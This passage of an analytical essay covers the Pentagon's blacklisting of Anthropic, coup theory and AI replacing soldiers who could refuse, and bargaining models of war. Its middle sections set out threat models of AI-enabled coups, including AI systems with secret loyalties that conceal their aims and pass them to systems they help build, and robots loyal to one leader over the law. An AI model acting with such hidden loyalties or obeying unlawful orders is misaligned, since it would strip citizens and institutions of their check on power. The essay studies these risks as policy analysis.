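The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. Anthropic is easier to describe as "any person" than as "an adversary", so each court could be right about its own statute. The wording does not explain why they disagreed about motive, since both were considering the same decision by the same officials. The best evidence for the majority is Hegseth's ultimatum, because he tied the threat to a contract clause rather than to anything Amodei had said in public. But a danger that disappears when a company signs a contract is not much like sabotage, so the government's case relied heavily on the broad definition.

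The evidence for the Pentagon's worry looks thin in Lin's account. The one refusal she describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation in a remark to another contractor, but the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that it had no objection. The D.C. Circuit only had to decide whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and weak evidence can meet that standard.

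On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

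### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order covers all new AI contracts, so Google, OpenAI and xAI must accept "any lawful use" in any they sign. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". He was a competitor writing in anger, so the memo is weak evidence of what the contract contains. Hegseth spoke of vendors who had never raised such concerns, but he named none in Lin's account of the meeting, so we can learn little about Google and xAI from his remark. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's appeal.

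A supplier that accepts the clause can still restrict its model in other ways. It can train the model to decline certain requests, or run a separate program that watches for misuse and blocks it. A written prohibition does little without such tools, as Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon shows. The company could not see what military users typed and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. A monitoring program on the government version of Claude scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the program could not intervene. The company would probably never have known if an officer had used Claude to search through Americans' private messages.

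Built-in limits would be harder to ignore, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts them at risk too. Katsas counted the restrictions trained into Claude among the reasons the Pentagon could exclude it. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" and then delivers a model that declines some lawful orders could face the same penalty as Anthropic.

### The case against a company veto

Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but neither can dismiss the unelected executives of a company such as Anthropic when its contract terms keep a tool out of the military's hands. Klare quotes Michael making the same point about surveillance: "We won't have any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties." The objection applies even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, because another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a country where it has no customers,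 or to investigate its own investors. People who welcome Anthropic's veto would have trouble explaining why that supplier's veto is illegitimate.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But a commander has to know before an operation what the software will do. "Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, and a dispute over what it covers could start during an operation. The appeals court majority took this concern seriously and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of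 Anthropic* (2026).

The strongest evidence that Anthropic wanted something like a veto is Michael's sworn account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said the company's leaders told him the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have given a few employees of a private company a say over individual operations, possibly while they were under way.

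The word "veto" fits the two limits less well, because a veto stops someone else from acting, whereas Anthropic declined to help with two kinds of act that the Pentagon remained free to carry out with another company's model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon can pick whichever vendor it likes. The democratic argument therefore supports a decision not to buy Claude. It perhaps also supports a rule that contractors must not use Claude in work for the Pentagon, since Anthropic's restrictions could otherwise apply again through a subcontract. It does not support Hegseth's order that defence contractors stop using Claude in their unrelated civilian business.

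### How much "lawful" rules out

Pentagon officials told Anthropic that they did not intend to use AI for domestic surveillance and that people would always oversee unmanned weapons. If so, the two prohibitions would have barely restricted what the military planned to do. But a statement of intent is not binding, and under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit on how the military uses the AI.

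Surveillance law has gaps because lawmakers could rely on practical obstacles. An agency might lawfully hold millions of records and still lack the staff to read them. AI removes that obstacle without changing what the agency may collect. Klare describes a system Palantir designed for Immigration and Customs Enforcement that can combine passport, Social Security and tax records into a file on one person. He found no sign of Pentagon involvement, but the same method would work on any data the Pentagon holds.

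The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. The department can also rewrite the directive. If it loosened the rule, a contract that allows any lawful use would allow more than it did when the company signed, without the company's consent.

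Even a clear law may not restrain an executive that can act on its own interpretation before a court reviews it. For example, Hegseth forbade contractors all commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately, though government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him that power. Contractors were already reviewing their ties to the company when Lin suspended the order on 26 March. At a later hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no. Anthropic knew about the order and could afford to sue, but people under secret surveillance usually have no way to learn of it, let alone challenge it in court.

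Defenders of the clause can reply that if the law is too weak, Congress should strengthen it, as several bills now propose. A contract is a poor substitute because it covers one company's product, it expires, and the public has no part in writing it. This is a good argument for legislation, but it does not make "lawful" a stronger limit until Congress acts.

### Refusal when a competitor is ready

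Hegseth told Amodei that he had other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI's announcement three days later bore him out. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had ended the same way. A supplier's refusal can stop a use of force only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose four companies could do a job and each has an even chance of declining it, independently of the others. The chance that all four decline is

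(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

or about 6%. The numbers are invented, but the chance shrinks quickly as capable suppliers multiply. It would be higher if the companies' decisions were linked, for example through an industry standard or pressure from employees who share the same objections.

Punishment makes each company less willing to refuse. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked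 power" over contractors. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dissent reached much the same conclusion.

A supplier's refusal can still cause delay. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth insisted that Anthropic keep supplying it for up to six months, which he would not have needed to do if a replacement had been ready. How long a delay lasts depends on how far ahead the supplier's product is. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it to government partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it.

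## Replacing soldiers, officers and police who could refuse

The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Anthropic, but a leader who sends troops against a parliament or a crowd has only hours, and so has to rely on the soldiers and police already in uniform. The order fails if enough of them refuse or wait to see who wins. If machines obeyed such orders, the leader would no longer depend on soldiers and police to carry them out.

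### How ten soldiers can take a country

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people inside the state. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a sitting president or prime minister strips the courts and the legislature of the power to stop him. In the 1970s there were about a dozen military coup attempts a year, and roughly half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Established democracies have hardly ever had a military coup.

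Some coups need very few troops. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These cases seem to contradict the idea that force needs wide cooperation. The political scientist Naunihal Singh resolved this apparent contradiction in *Seizing Power* (2014), using a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana.

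Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which everyone has a reason to do what everyone else is doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Singh drew this conclusion from the accounts of Ghanaian officers, most of whom said that their politics had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh rejected two earlier views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side and that it is a kind of election among officers.

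A coup may depend on whether two battalion commanders join it. If both stay loyal, the coup fails and they keep their posts. If both join, it succeeds and they probably still keep their posts. If they split, one of them ends up in prison, or their men shoot at each other. The coup can succeed even if neither commander likes the plotters, as long as each expects the other to join.

Ten soldiers can take a country if thousands of others stand aside, so plotters try to make victory look settled before it is. They seize the radio station and announce that the army is behind them, a tactic that Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters call the generals together and declare that everyone present supports the coup, and nobody objects.

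In the model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), opinion can shift fast partly because winners purge losers, so undecided officers hurry to pick a side. Extra people help the plotters only if they bring weapons, command over others or closeness to the centre of power.

Singh's account probably gives too little weight to conviction and to civilians. Seven of the eight coups the book studies closely took place in Ghana, and Orbach offers counterexamples from elsewhere. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assumed that soldiers would not follow them while he lived, and the plot collapsed when he survived their bomb. In Turkey in 2016 the plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Even in these cases, the plotters failed because people they needed refused to comply.

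### Refusal in Moscow, Beijing and Seoul

Leaders can call off an attack just because they expect their troops to refuse. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials and generals tried to take power in Moscow with far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters had. Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. Orbach writes that the plotters became almost certain their troops would disobey and cancelled their assault on the parliament at the last moment.

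An open refusal may achieve less. On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, received an order to send 15,000 armed troops to Beijing, where protesters had filled Tiananmen Square. A six-hour video of his trial has leaked, which Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* describes as nearly unprecedented. In the trial transcript, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu told the court that battle lines are clear in war, whereas in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together". He said that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him. But despite his refusal, he passed the order to his political commissar by telephone and did nothing to obstruct the troops.

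The army entered Beijing without Xu and killed hundreds of people, by the lowest estimates. The leadership could replace Xu as a commander, but the prosecutor dwelt on another danger, that news of his refusal had spread. He read out foreign press reports and a leaflet from the square that called Xu a "Hero of Democracy". If other commanders had heard the news and expected their colleagues to refuse too, the leadership could have faced the problem that defeated the Moscow plotters.

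South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had the cooperation of his most senior officials when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Hours earlier, he had met the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, the Seoul police chief and the defence minister at a safe house to plan it. The police then sent about 300 officers, Newsday reported, and the Constitutional Court later found that Cho had known the orders were unlawful. Yoon also told soldiers to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). The soldiers failed, and lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances. The National Assembly voted within two and a half hours to end martial law, which was over after six hours.

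The barricades may have hindered the soldiers more than any reluctance of their own, but they did not shoot their way in. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that the judges spared him the death penalty partly because of efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. The former defence minister received 30 years and Cho received 12, though appeals followed. The Constitutional Court had already removed Yoon in 2025, partly because of what he did to the soldiers. It said that he had set troops against "ordinary people", The Korea Times (2025) reported. Soldiers and police officers who obey such an order risk prison if it fails, and have to face the people they are sent against. A machine has neither of these reasons to hesitate, although the people who deploy it could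 still go to prison.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a president gives an unlawful order to 100 crews, and each crew has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. If automation lets ten operators do the same work, the chance that all obey rises to 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. With a single operator it is 95%. The people in this example are equally willing to refuse in all three cases. There are just fewer of them.

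Real crews do not decide separately. They have the same officers and hear the same news, and on Singh's account they watch each other for signs of which way things are going. So suppose that nine times out of ten the order looks likely to succeed, and each crew then has only a 1% chance of refusing. One time in ten it looks doomed, and the chance is 41%. The average is still 5%, because

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

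but the outcomes are very different.

| Outcome | Crews decide separately | Crews react to the same news |
|---|---|---|
| A single operator obeys | 95% | 95% |
| All of 10 obey | 60% | 81% |
| All of 100 obey | 0.6% | 33% |
| At least 90 of 100 obey | 99% | 90% |
| At least 20 of 100 refuse | about 1 in 10 million | 10% |

A large human force limits a leader mainly because refusal can spread through it, and less because individual crews might refuse on their own. In this invented example, the president can almost always count on 90 out of 100 crews if they decide separately. Few operations need every crew, so the president can send others to do the work of the few who refuse. Mass refusal becomes a serious possibility only when crews influence one another or respond to the same events, as the troops in Petrograd did in 1917.

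Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of shared reactions, because they respond in nearly the same way to the same order and information. A hundred drones running one model are therefore closer to one operator than to a hundred. If the model obeys unlawful orders, there is no crew left to mutiny, but if it refuses them, every machine refuses at once, which no human army could guarantee. The people who decide how the model behaves thus gain much of the power that crews used to share.

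### Three ways to lose the human check

Davidson and colleagues see three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state.

| Danger | Who could exploit it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Heads of state and senior commanders; company chiefs within their own firms | AI and robots that can fully replace soldiers or officials, in wide use |
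| Secret loyalties | Mainly executives of a leading AI company; possibly officials or a foreign state | AI that does most AI research with little human oversight, and whose products reach the government or the armed forces |
| Exclusive access | A few company executives or senior officials | AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking |

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one leader rather than the law or the institution it works for. This could happen without a plot. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state argues that they should obey the commander-in-chief, as human soldiers do. The developers train them to follow both the law and the leader, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Existing military systems follow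 instructions and leave their human operators to judge whether an order is legal, so removing the operators also removes that judgement unless someone has built a replacement for it.

Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president might even be legal in the United States. Davidson thinks the Constitution is clearly meant to limit presidential control of the military, but its text was not written with robots in mind. The whole force would not have to be loyal. If a tenth of the machines backed the leader and the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that could be enough. This follows closely from Singh's account, in which plotters in Ghana had to persuade thousands of soldiers to stand aside. A designer could build that response into the machines in advance.

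An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Researchers have trained AI models to conceal their aims, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover, and hiding something subtler in a leading model would have taken many people's work. Davidson and colleagues fear that if AI takes over AI research, an executive would no longer need human accomplices, and a compromised system could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps to build, including military ones.

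This would remove two obstacles that have kept arms makers from staging their own coups. Soldiers have had to operate their weapons, and a state that buys from several companies would be safe unless those companies colluded. Davidson knew of no case in which a weapons manufacturer had seized power. The closest precedents are American fruit companies that helped arrange coups in poor countries, and Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries marched towards Moscow in 2023 and then turned back.

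Exclusive access is the most speculative of the three, because so much depends on how powerful AI becomes. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates of the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

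copies of a human-level worker. The range is enormous, and the calculation assumes the human-level ability that it is meant to put to work. But someone who alone controlled even a million expert workers could use them to plan a takeover or to break into the army's machines. In the most extreme scenario they could design and build a new force in secret, with no employees who might report it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself, so making AI obedient would not prevent it. The paper expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people and institutions make decisions no faster than before. It calculates that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. New weapons such as drone swarms could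 then reach the armed forces before a legislature had decided whose orders the weapons should obey. The paper also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before such AI arrives, because whoever gains control first has little reason to sign one afterwards.

### Rulers who distrust their armies

Automation could remove a check on leaders, which worries people in democracies but may appeal to authoritarian rulers. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, give three motives for Russia and China to push military AI further than the United States would like: their shrinking working-age populations, fear of American power, and the threat that totalitarian regimes face from their own soldiers. Autonomous weapons reduce a ruler's dependence on people who might turn against him and put more of the force under central control.

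Xu's trial shows that rulers have a real motive to replace officers who could refuse. China's leaders needed generals to carry out their order, but Xu refused and proposed that civilian bodies discuss the matter first. A ruler can also try to keep officers in line through fear, but Capozza's model suggests that terror severe enough to end the risk of a coup also leaves a state that is not worth having. With loyal machines, a ruler would not need fear or favours to secure obedience.

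Hill and Gerras give no example of a ruler who automated a force because he distrusted it, and a ruler would have good reasons to hesitate. Rulers afraid of coups have often kept several armed organisations that watch one another. If the same software ran all of them, whoever captured it would control them all. The ruler would also depend on engineers whose work he cannot check, instead of generals whose ambitions he at least understands. Davidson still thinks the risk of an AI-enabled executive coup is very large in China and Russia, because their leaders have already overcome most of the obstacles that a democratic president would face. In such countries, automation would mostly entrench a ruler who already dominates the state.

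### Fuel, rivals and bad judgement

The people who fuel and repair the machines could still refuse, and a few technicians who shut down a network could stop more weapons than a mutinous battalion. Davidson and colleagues reply that robots will eventually do this physical work. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Such robots would leave fewer people able to refuse, but this danger is more distant because it requires an automated economy as well as an automated army.

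Support staff are a weaker check on a coup itself than on the rule that follows. A coup may last only a day. The machines need full tanks and a working network when it begins, and the mechanic who fuelled them that morning had no unlawful order to refuse. Support staff could still make it hard for the new ruler to govern for years. Unwilling citizens did this after one of Ghana's coups, and the soldiers eventually handed back power.

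A legislature, a competing company or a suspicious general may also have powerful AI and could use it to uncover a plot or defend against one, which is a serious problem for the claim about exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs and accelerating research to leave only one or a few leading developers. But they acknowledge that the number of groups training very costly models grew from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, and that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds every year. Rival AI is less help against singular loyalty, because the government owns the robots and decides what software runs on them, so an opponent with an equally good model can't install it on them.

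Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that an executive who manages to give an AI a hidden loyalty should worry that it is hiding other loyalties from him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have private tests that it trusted. But he agreed that executives who were seriously afraid of losing control of their AI would be slower to spread it through the armed forces. He also pointed out that an army would use hundreds of specialised systems, not copies of one chatbot, and that military contractors would review the designs, so controlling them all in secret might be impossible. These difficulties apply mostly to company coups, because a president who openly demands loyal machines doesn't need secrecy.

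The hardest objection is that human soldiers and police are an unreliable check. Soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing, and Cho helped carry out orders he knew were unlawful. Soldiers also kill out of panic or revenge, which a machine need not do. A machine trained to refuse unlawful orders could behave better than many of the people it replaced, and Davidson and colleagues include law-following AI among their proposed safeguards. They doubt that armies will adopt it by default. Commanders may not want a weapon that can question their orders. An AI system also usually has less information about its situation than a person would, and its controllers can feed it false information. They could tell a robot outside a parliament that the unarmed lawmakers at the door are terrorists, when a soldier standing there could see who they were. A leader with a capable AI adviser could also try thousands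 of legal justifications until the robot accepted one.

The case for human soldiers is that their consciences differ and no single office can change them all quickly. This holds even if soldiers are no kinder than machines.

### How far armed forces are from this

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three dangers required AI much more advanced than any that existed then. They also judged that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. AI has improved quickly since, and now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, which brings the conditions for secret loyalties closer. Armed forces have changed more slowly. Some drones can select and attack targets without an operator, but a coup needs a force that can hold buildings and detain people for days, and no country has replaced its infantry or police with machines.

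Asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". Davidson reasoned that a coup might depend on two unlikely steps, each with about a 40% chance. Those figures multiply to 16%, and Davidson wondered aloud whether the answer should be higher, because a president and a company are separate routes to a coup. The estimate is mainly evidence that someone who has studied the question closely takes it seriously.

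Even without superintelligence or robot infantry, a force could depend on fewer people to obey orders. If one operator can direct ten drones instead of one, a force of 100 drones needs ten operators instead of 100. In the example above, this raises the chance that everyone obeys from 33% to 81%, even when the operators react to the same news.

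## The argument that cheaper force is used more readily

Once a leader has ordered an attack, automation leaves fewer people who might refuse to carry it out. It may also make leaders readier to give the order. The threshold for force is the point at which a leader judges that using force is worth its costs and risks, and many critics of military AI expect AI to lower it. Their argument runs as follows:

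1. Leaders weigh the costs of using force against what they expect to gain.
2. AI lowers some of those costs.
3. So leaders will use force in some cases where they would otherwise have held back.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else changes enough to cancel the saving. An opponent might buy the same weapons, for example. The philosopher Di Nucci points out in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* that making war easier to wage does not necessarily make it more likely, because other factors can intervene.

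### Five costs that AI might lower

By "cheaper" force, critics mostly mean force that costs fewer of a country's own soldiers their lives. The political scientists Sauer and Schörnig (2012) write in *Killer drones* that a democratic public will bear heavy losses in a war of survival but far fewer in a "war of choice", such as a humanitarian intervention. Taking soldiers out of danger therefore makes the most difference in wars that a country could avoid. Remote-controlled aircraft already keep pilots out of danger, so AI may save more soldiers' lives on the ground than in the air. Gartzke (2019) explains in *Blood and robots* that ground combat has been hard to automate because it has needed human judgement on the spot.

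The financial savings are less certain. A drone needs no life-support system, and its operator costs less to train than a fighter pilot. But Sauer and Schörnig cite a report that a single Predator or Reaper drone needed as many as 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and process its images. Remote control moved these people away from the fighting without replacing them. AI that flies the aircraft and sorts the images could replace many of them.

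The time needed to prepare discourages leaders from using force partly because it gives others a chance to react. Calling up reservists and shipping tanks abroad gives parliament, allies and the enemy weeks to respond. Machines need no training and can go straight from the factory to the front. A drone that carries both sensors and missiles also cuts the delay between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes or seconds.

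Political exposure is the risk of a backlash at home or abroad. Di Nucci suspects that drones lower the threshold for using force more by reducing this risk than by reducing casualties. Defending drone strikes in May 2013, President Obama warned that manned operations would lead people to see Americans as "occupying armies" and might set off an international crisis. Di Nucci takes this to mean that drones were easier to use because other governments objected to them less, apart from the safety of American troops. Drone strikes are also harder for journalists to cover than manned operations. If this is right, drones could lower the threshold even if revenge attacks killed more of the country's own civilians, though Di Nucci has no evidence that they have done so. Full autonomy might increase political exposure, since the public in all nine countries surveyed for *Beyond Killer Robots* liked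 it least of all the military uses of AI.

The last restraint on using force is the prospect of blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, neither its programmer, its commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. Hellström predicted in 2012 that people would increasingly blame the weapon itself, according to MINT Lab's literature review *AI in War and by the Military*. Asaro argues in *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010) that the danger depends on how institutions respond. If a robot destroys a school and the people who sent it answer for the deaths just as they would after a missile strike, the robot changes little. The danger arises when they escape responsibility because they relied on a safety mechanism that was supposed to stop it. AI weakens this restraint only if courts and armies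 accept that excuse.

### From Kant to the drone war

The first premise goes back at least to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* of 1795. Kant argued that citizens whose consent was needed for war would be "very cautious in commencing such a poor game", because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who regards the state as his property, by contrast, can go to war without giving up even his banquets and hunts. AI could partly remove this restraint on republics without taking away anyone's vote, because citizens who expect none of their own soldiers to die have one less reason to refuse consent.

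In the nineteenth century, the British politician Richard Cobden, whom Gartzke quotes, drew a hopeful conclusion from the same premise. He expected industrial weapons to consume so much material and property that warring powers would soon come to their senses or run out of resources. Two world wars then showed how much cost leaders and publics will accept when they think enough is at stake. The decision to use force therefore depends on the expected gain as well as the cost, and a change in cost matters most when the expected gain is modest.

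Kant's passage became important again in the 1980s, when researchers found that democracies had hardly ever fought one another since 1815. Some concluded that wars would disappear if citizens had to approve them. Sauer and Schörnig reply that "very cautious" citizens would weigh the decision but could still choose to fight. Aversion to casualties leads a public to oppose a bloody war, but gives it little reason to oppose one in which none of its own soldiers die. Before drones, democracies had tried to satisfy this public by hiring private military companies or by combining air power with local allies. Drones were more attractive because they also promised to save money and spare civilians. Of the 34 countries with medium or large drones in 2011, 24 were democracies, although Sauer and Schörnig accept that wealth and technology explain part of this.

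Asaro gives Pakistan as an example. The United States was not at war with Pakistan but wanted to attack the Taliban there. Without drones, it would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, commit an act of war against Pakistan, or risk losing pilots and commandos in covert raids. Armed drones gave it another option, which Pakistani officials condemned in public but apparently tolerated. Asaro calls the policy one of "political expediency". The case fits the argument well because drones gave American leaders an option that had not been politically available before, rather than just making an existing plan easier. However, it cannot show what those leaders would have done without drones.

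In 2017 Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann considered crises in which both sides have autonomous weapons. The weapons might react to one another faster than people could intervene, and so start a war that no leader had chosen. This danger is separate from the one in the cost argument, which is that leaders will choose to use force more readily.

### The bargaining model

War destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement the war would produce. The political scientist Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why they sometimes fail to do so.

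Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b. These amounts include deaths and damage as well as money, and the model measures them against the value of the prize. A can therefore expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Both prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

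p − a < x < p + b

The range of peaceful divisions has a width of a + b, so a peaceful division always exists as long as war costs something. This assumes that the states can divide the prize and are not risk-seeking.

Suppose that p = 0.6, a = 0.10 and b = 0.15. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 to a war. If automation cuts A's cost to 0.02, the range shrinks:

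0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58 and 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75

If A holds 0.55 of the territory, it would have preferred the status quo when war was worth only 0.50 to it, but now that war is worth 0.58, it prefers to fight.

That still does not produce a war. B holds 0.45 and expects only 0.25 from fighting, so it would give up a little territory to keep the peace. If it raises A's share to 0.60, both sides are better off than if they fought. With perfect information and agreements that both sides will keep, cheaper force gives A a better bargain without any fighting. A count of wars would miss this effect, but A has still gained coercive power, since it got the territory by threat.

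### Why bargaining can still fail

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states end up fighting, one of which is private information. A state may not know how much its opponent is willing to suffer, and it cannot find out by asking, because the opponent has a reason to exaggerate. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

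Fearon shows that if A cannot learn B's cost, and A's own cost is small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war. To put numbers on this, keep p at 0.6 and suppose A knows only that B's cost lies somewhere between 0 and 0.30, with every value equally likely. A demands a share x, and B fights if its cost is less than x − 0.6. A higher demand wins more territory if B gives in, but makes a war more likely. If m is the highest cost B might have, A does best to demand

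x = p + (m − a)/2

and the chance of war is (m − a)/2m, or zero if a is at least as large as m. When war costs A 0.10, it demands 0.70 and the chance of war is 33%. When war costs A only 0.02, it demands 0.74 and the chance rises to 47%. The numbers are invented, but they show how the cost argument can work even between rational states. A does not want a war in either case. It bargains harder because it has less to fear from one.

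The other reason is a commitment problem, in which an agreement would suit both sides but one of them would have a reason to break it. Cheaper attack does not create such a problem by itself, but it can make an existing one worse. Suppose A wins with probability 0.70 if it strikes first and 0.50 if B does. With the original costs of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, A will keep to any agreement that gives it more than 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and B to any that gives A less than 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. Peace is possible within that narrow range. If A's cost falls to 0.02, A needs more than 0.68, but B will still keep only to agreements that give A less than 0.65. Whatever they agree, at least one side now has a reason to attack first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to cause a war alone, and notes that even the leaders of 1914 did not reason this way. He thinks it more likely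 that such an advantage narrows the range and makes other problems harder to solve.

A declining state also faces a commitment problem. It may attack now because its growing rival cannot credibly promise to make only modest demands later. If war would take fewer lives and less money from the declining state, a smaller decline would be enough to make an attack worthwhile.

The model treats each state as a single person who bears all the losses of a war, which leaves out rulers like Kant's monarch. Fearon sets aside leaders who profit from wars while other people bear the losses, though he considers them very important in practice. Such leaders lose little even when soldiers die, so sparing soldiers' lives should affect a dictator's decisions less than those of an elected leader, who has to face the soldiers' families at the polls. A dictator may gain more from no longer having to worry about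 whether the soldiers will obey.

### Cheaper force for the defender

One objection is that although leaders weigh costs and AI lowers them, this does not lead to more force, because the defender can buy machines too. If fighting costs B less, its threat to resist is more believable, and A has to demand less. Much of this holds in the same example when automation cuts each side's costs to a fifth.

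| Who automates | A's cost | Range of B's possible costs | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.70 | 33% |
| Only A | 0.02 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.74 | 47% |
| Only B | 0.10 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Both | 0.02 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.62 | 33% |

If both sides automate, A demands much less than before and the risk of war is unchanged. If only the defender automates, the risk disappears. So the cost argument depends heavily on who gets the cheaper weapons. It applies best when a powerful state has them and its enemy does not, which Gartzke expects to happen first. That situation may not last. The Egmont Institute's *No Monopoly Left* describes how drones, which rich states once regarded as theirs alone, have spread as far as Burkina Faso.

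Proponents of the cost argument can reply that deterrence works only if the attacker knows about the defender's advantage. Suppose both sides have automated, but A still thinks B's cost could be as high as 0.30. A demands 0.74, which B would accept only if war cost it at least 0.14. B's cost is at most 0.06, so it will certainly fight. States often hide their strengths because revealing them would help the enemy plan. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not show Russia how good its army was without giving up some of its advantage, and Russia refused to compromise. An army would have similar reasons to keep its best targeting software secret.

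Gartzke adds that machines are a poor way to show determination. A country that sends soldiers to defend an ally risks their lives, but one that sends robots may not care enough to risk anything else. An attacker could destroy the robots and wait to see whether people follow. Sending robots puts fewer of the defender's people at risk, but it also gives the attacker less of the evidence that would have made it back down.

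### Lost machines and smaller bombs

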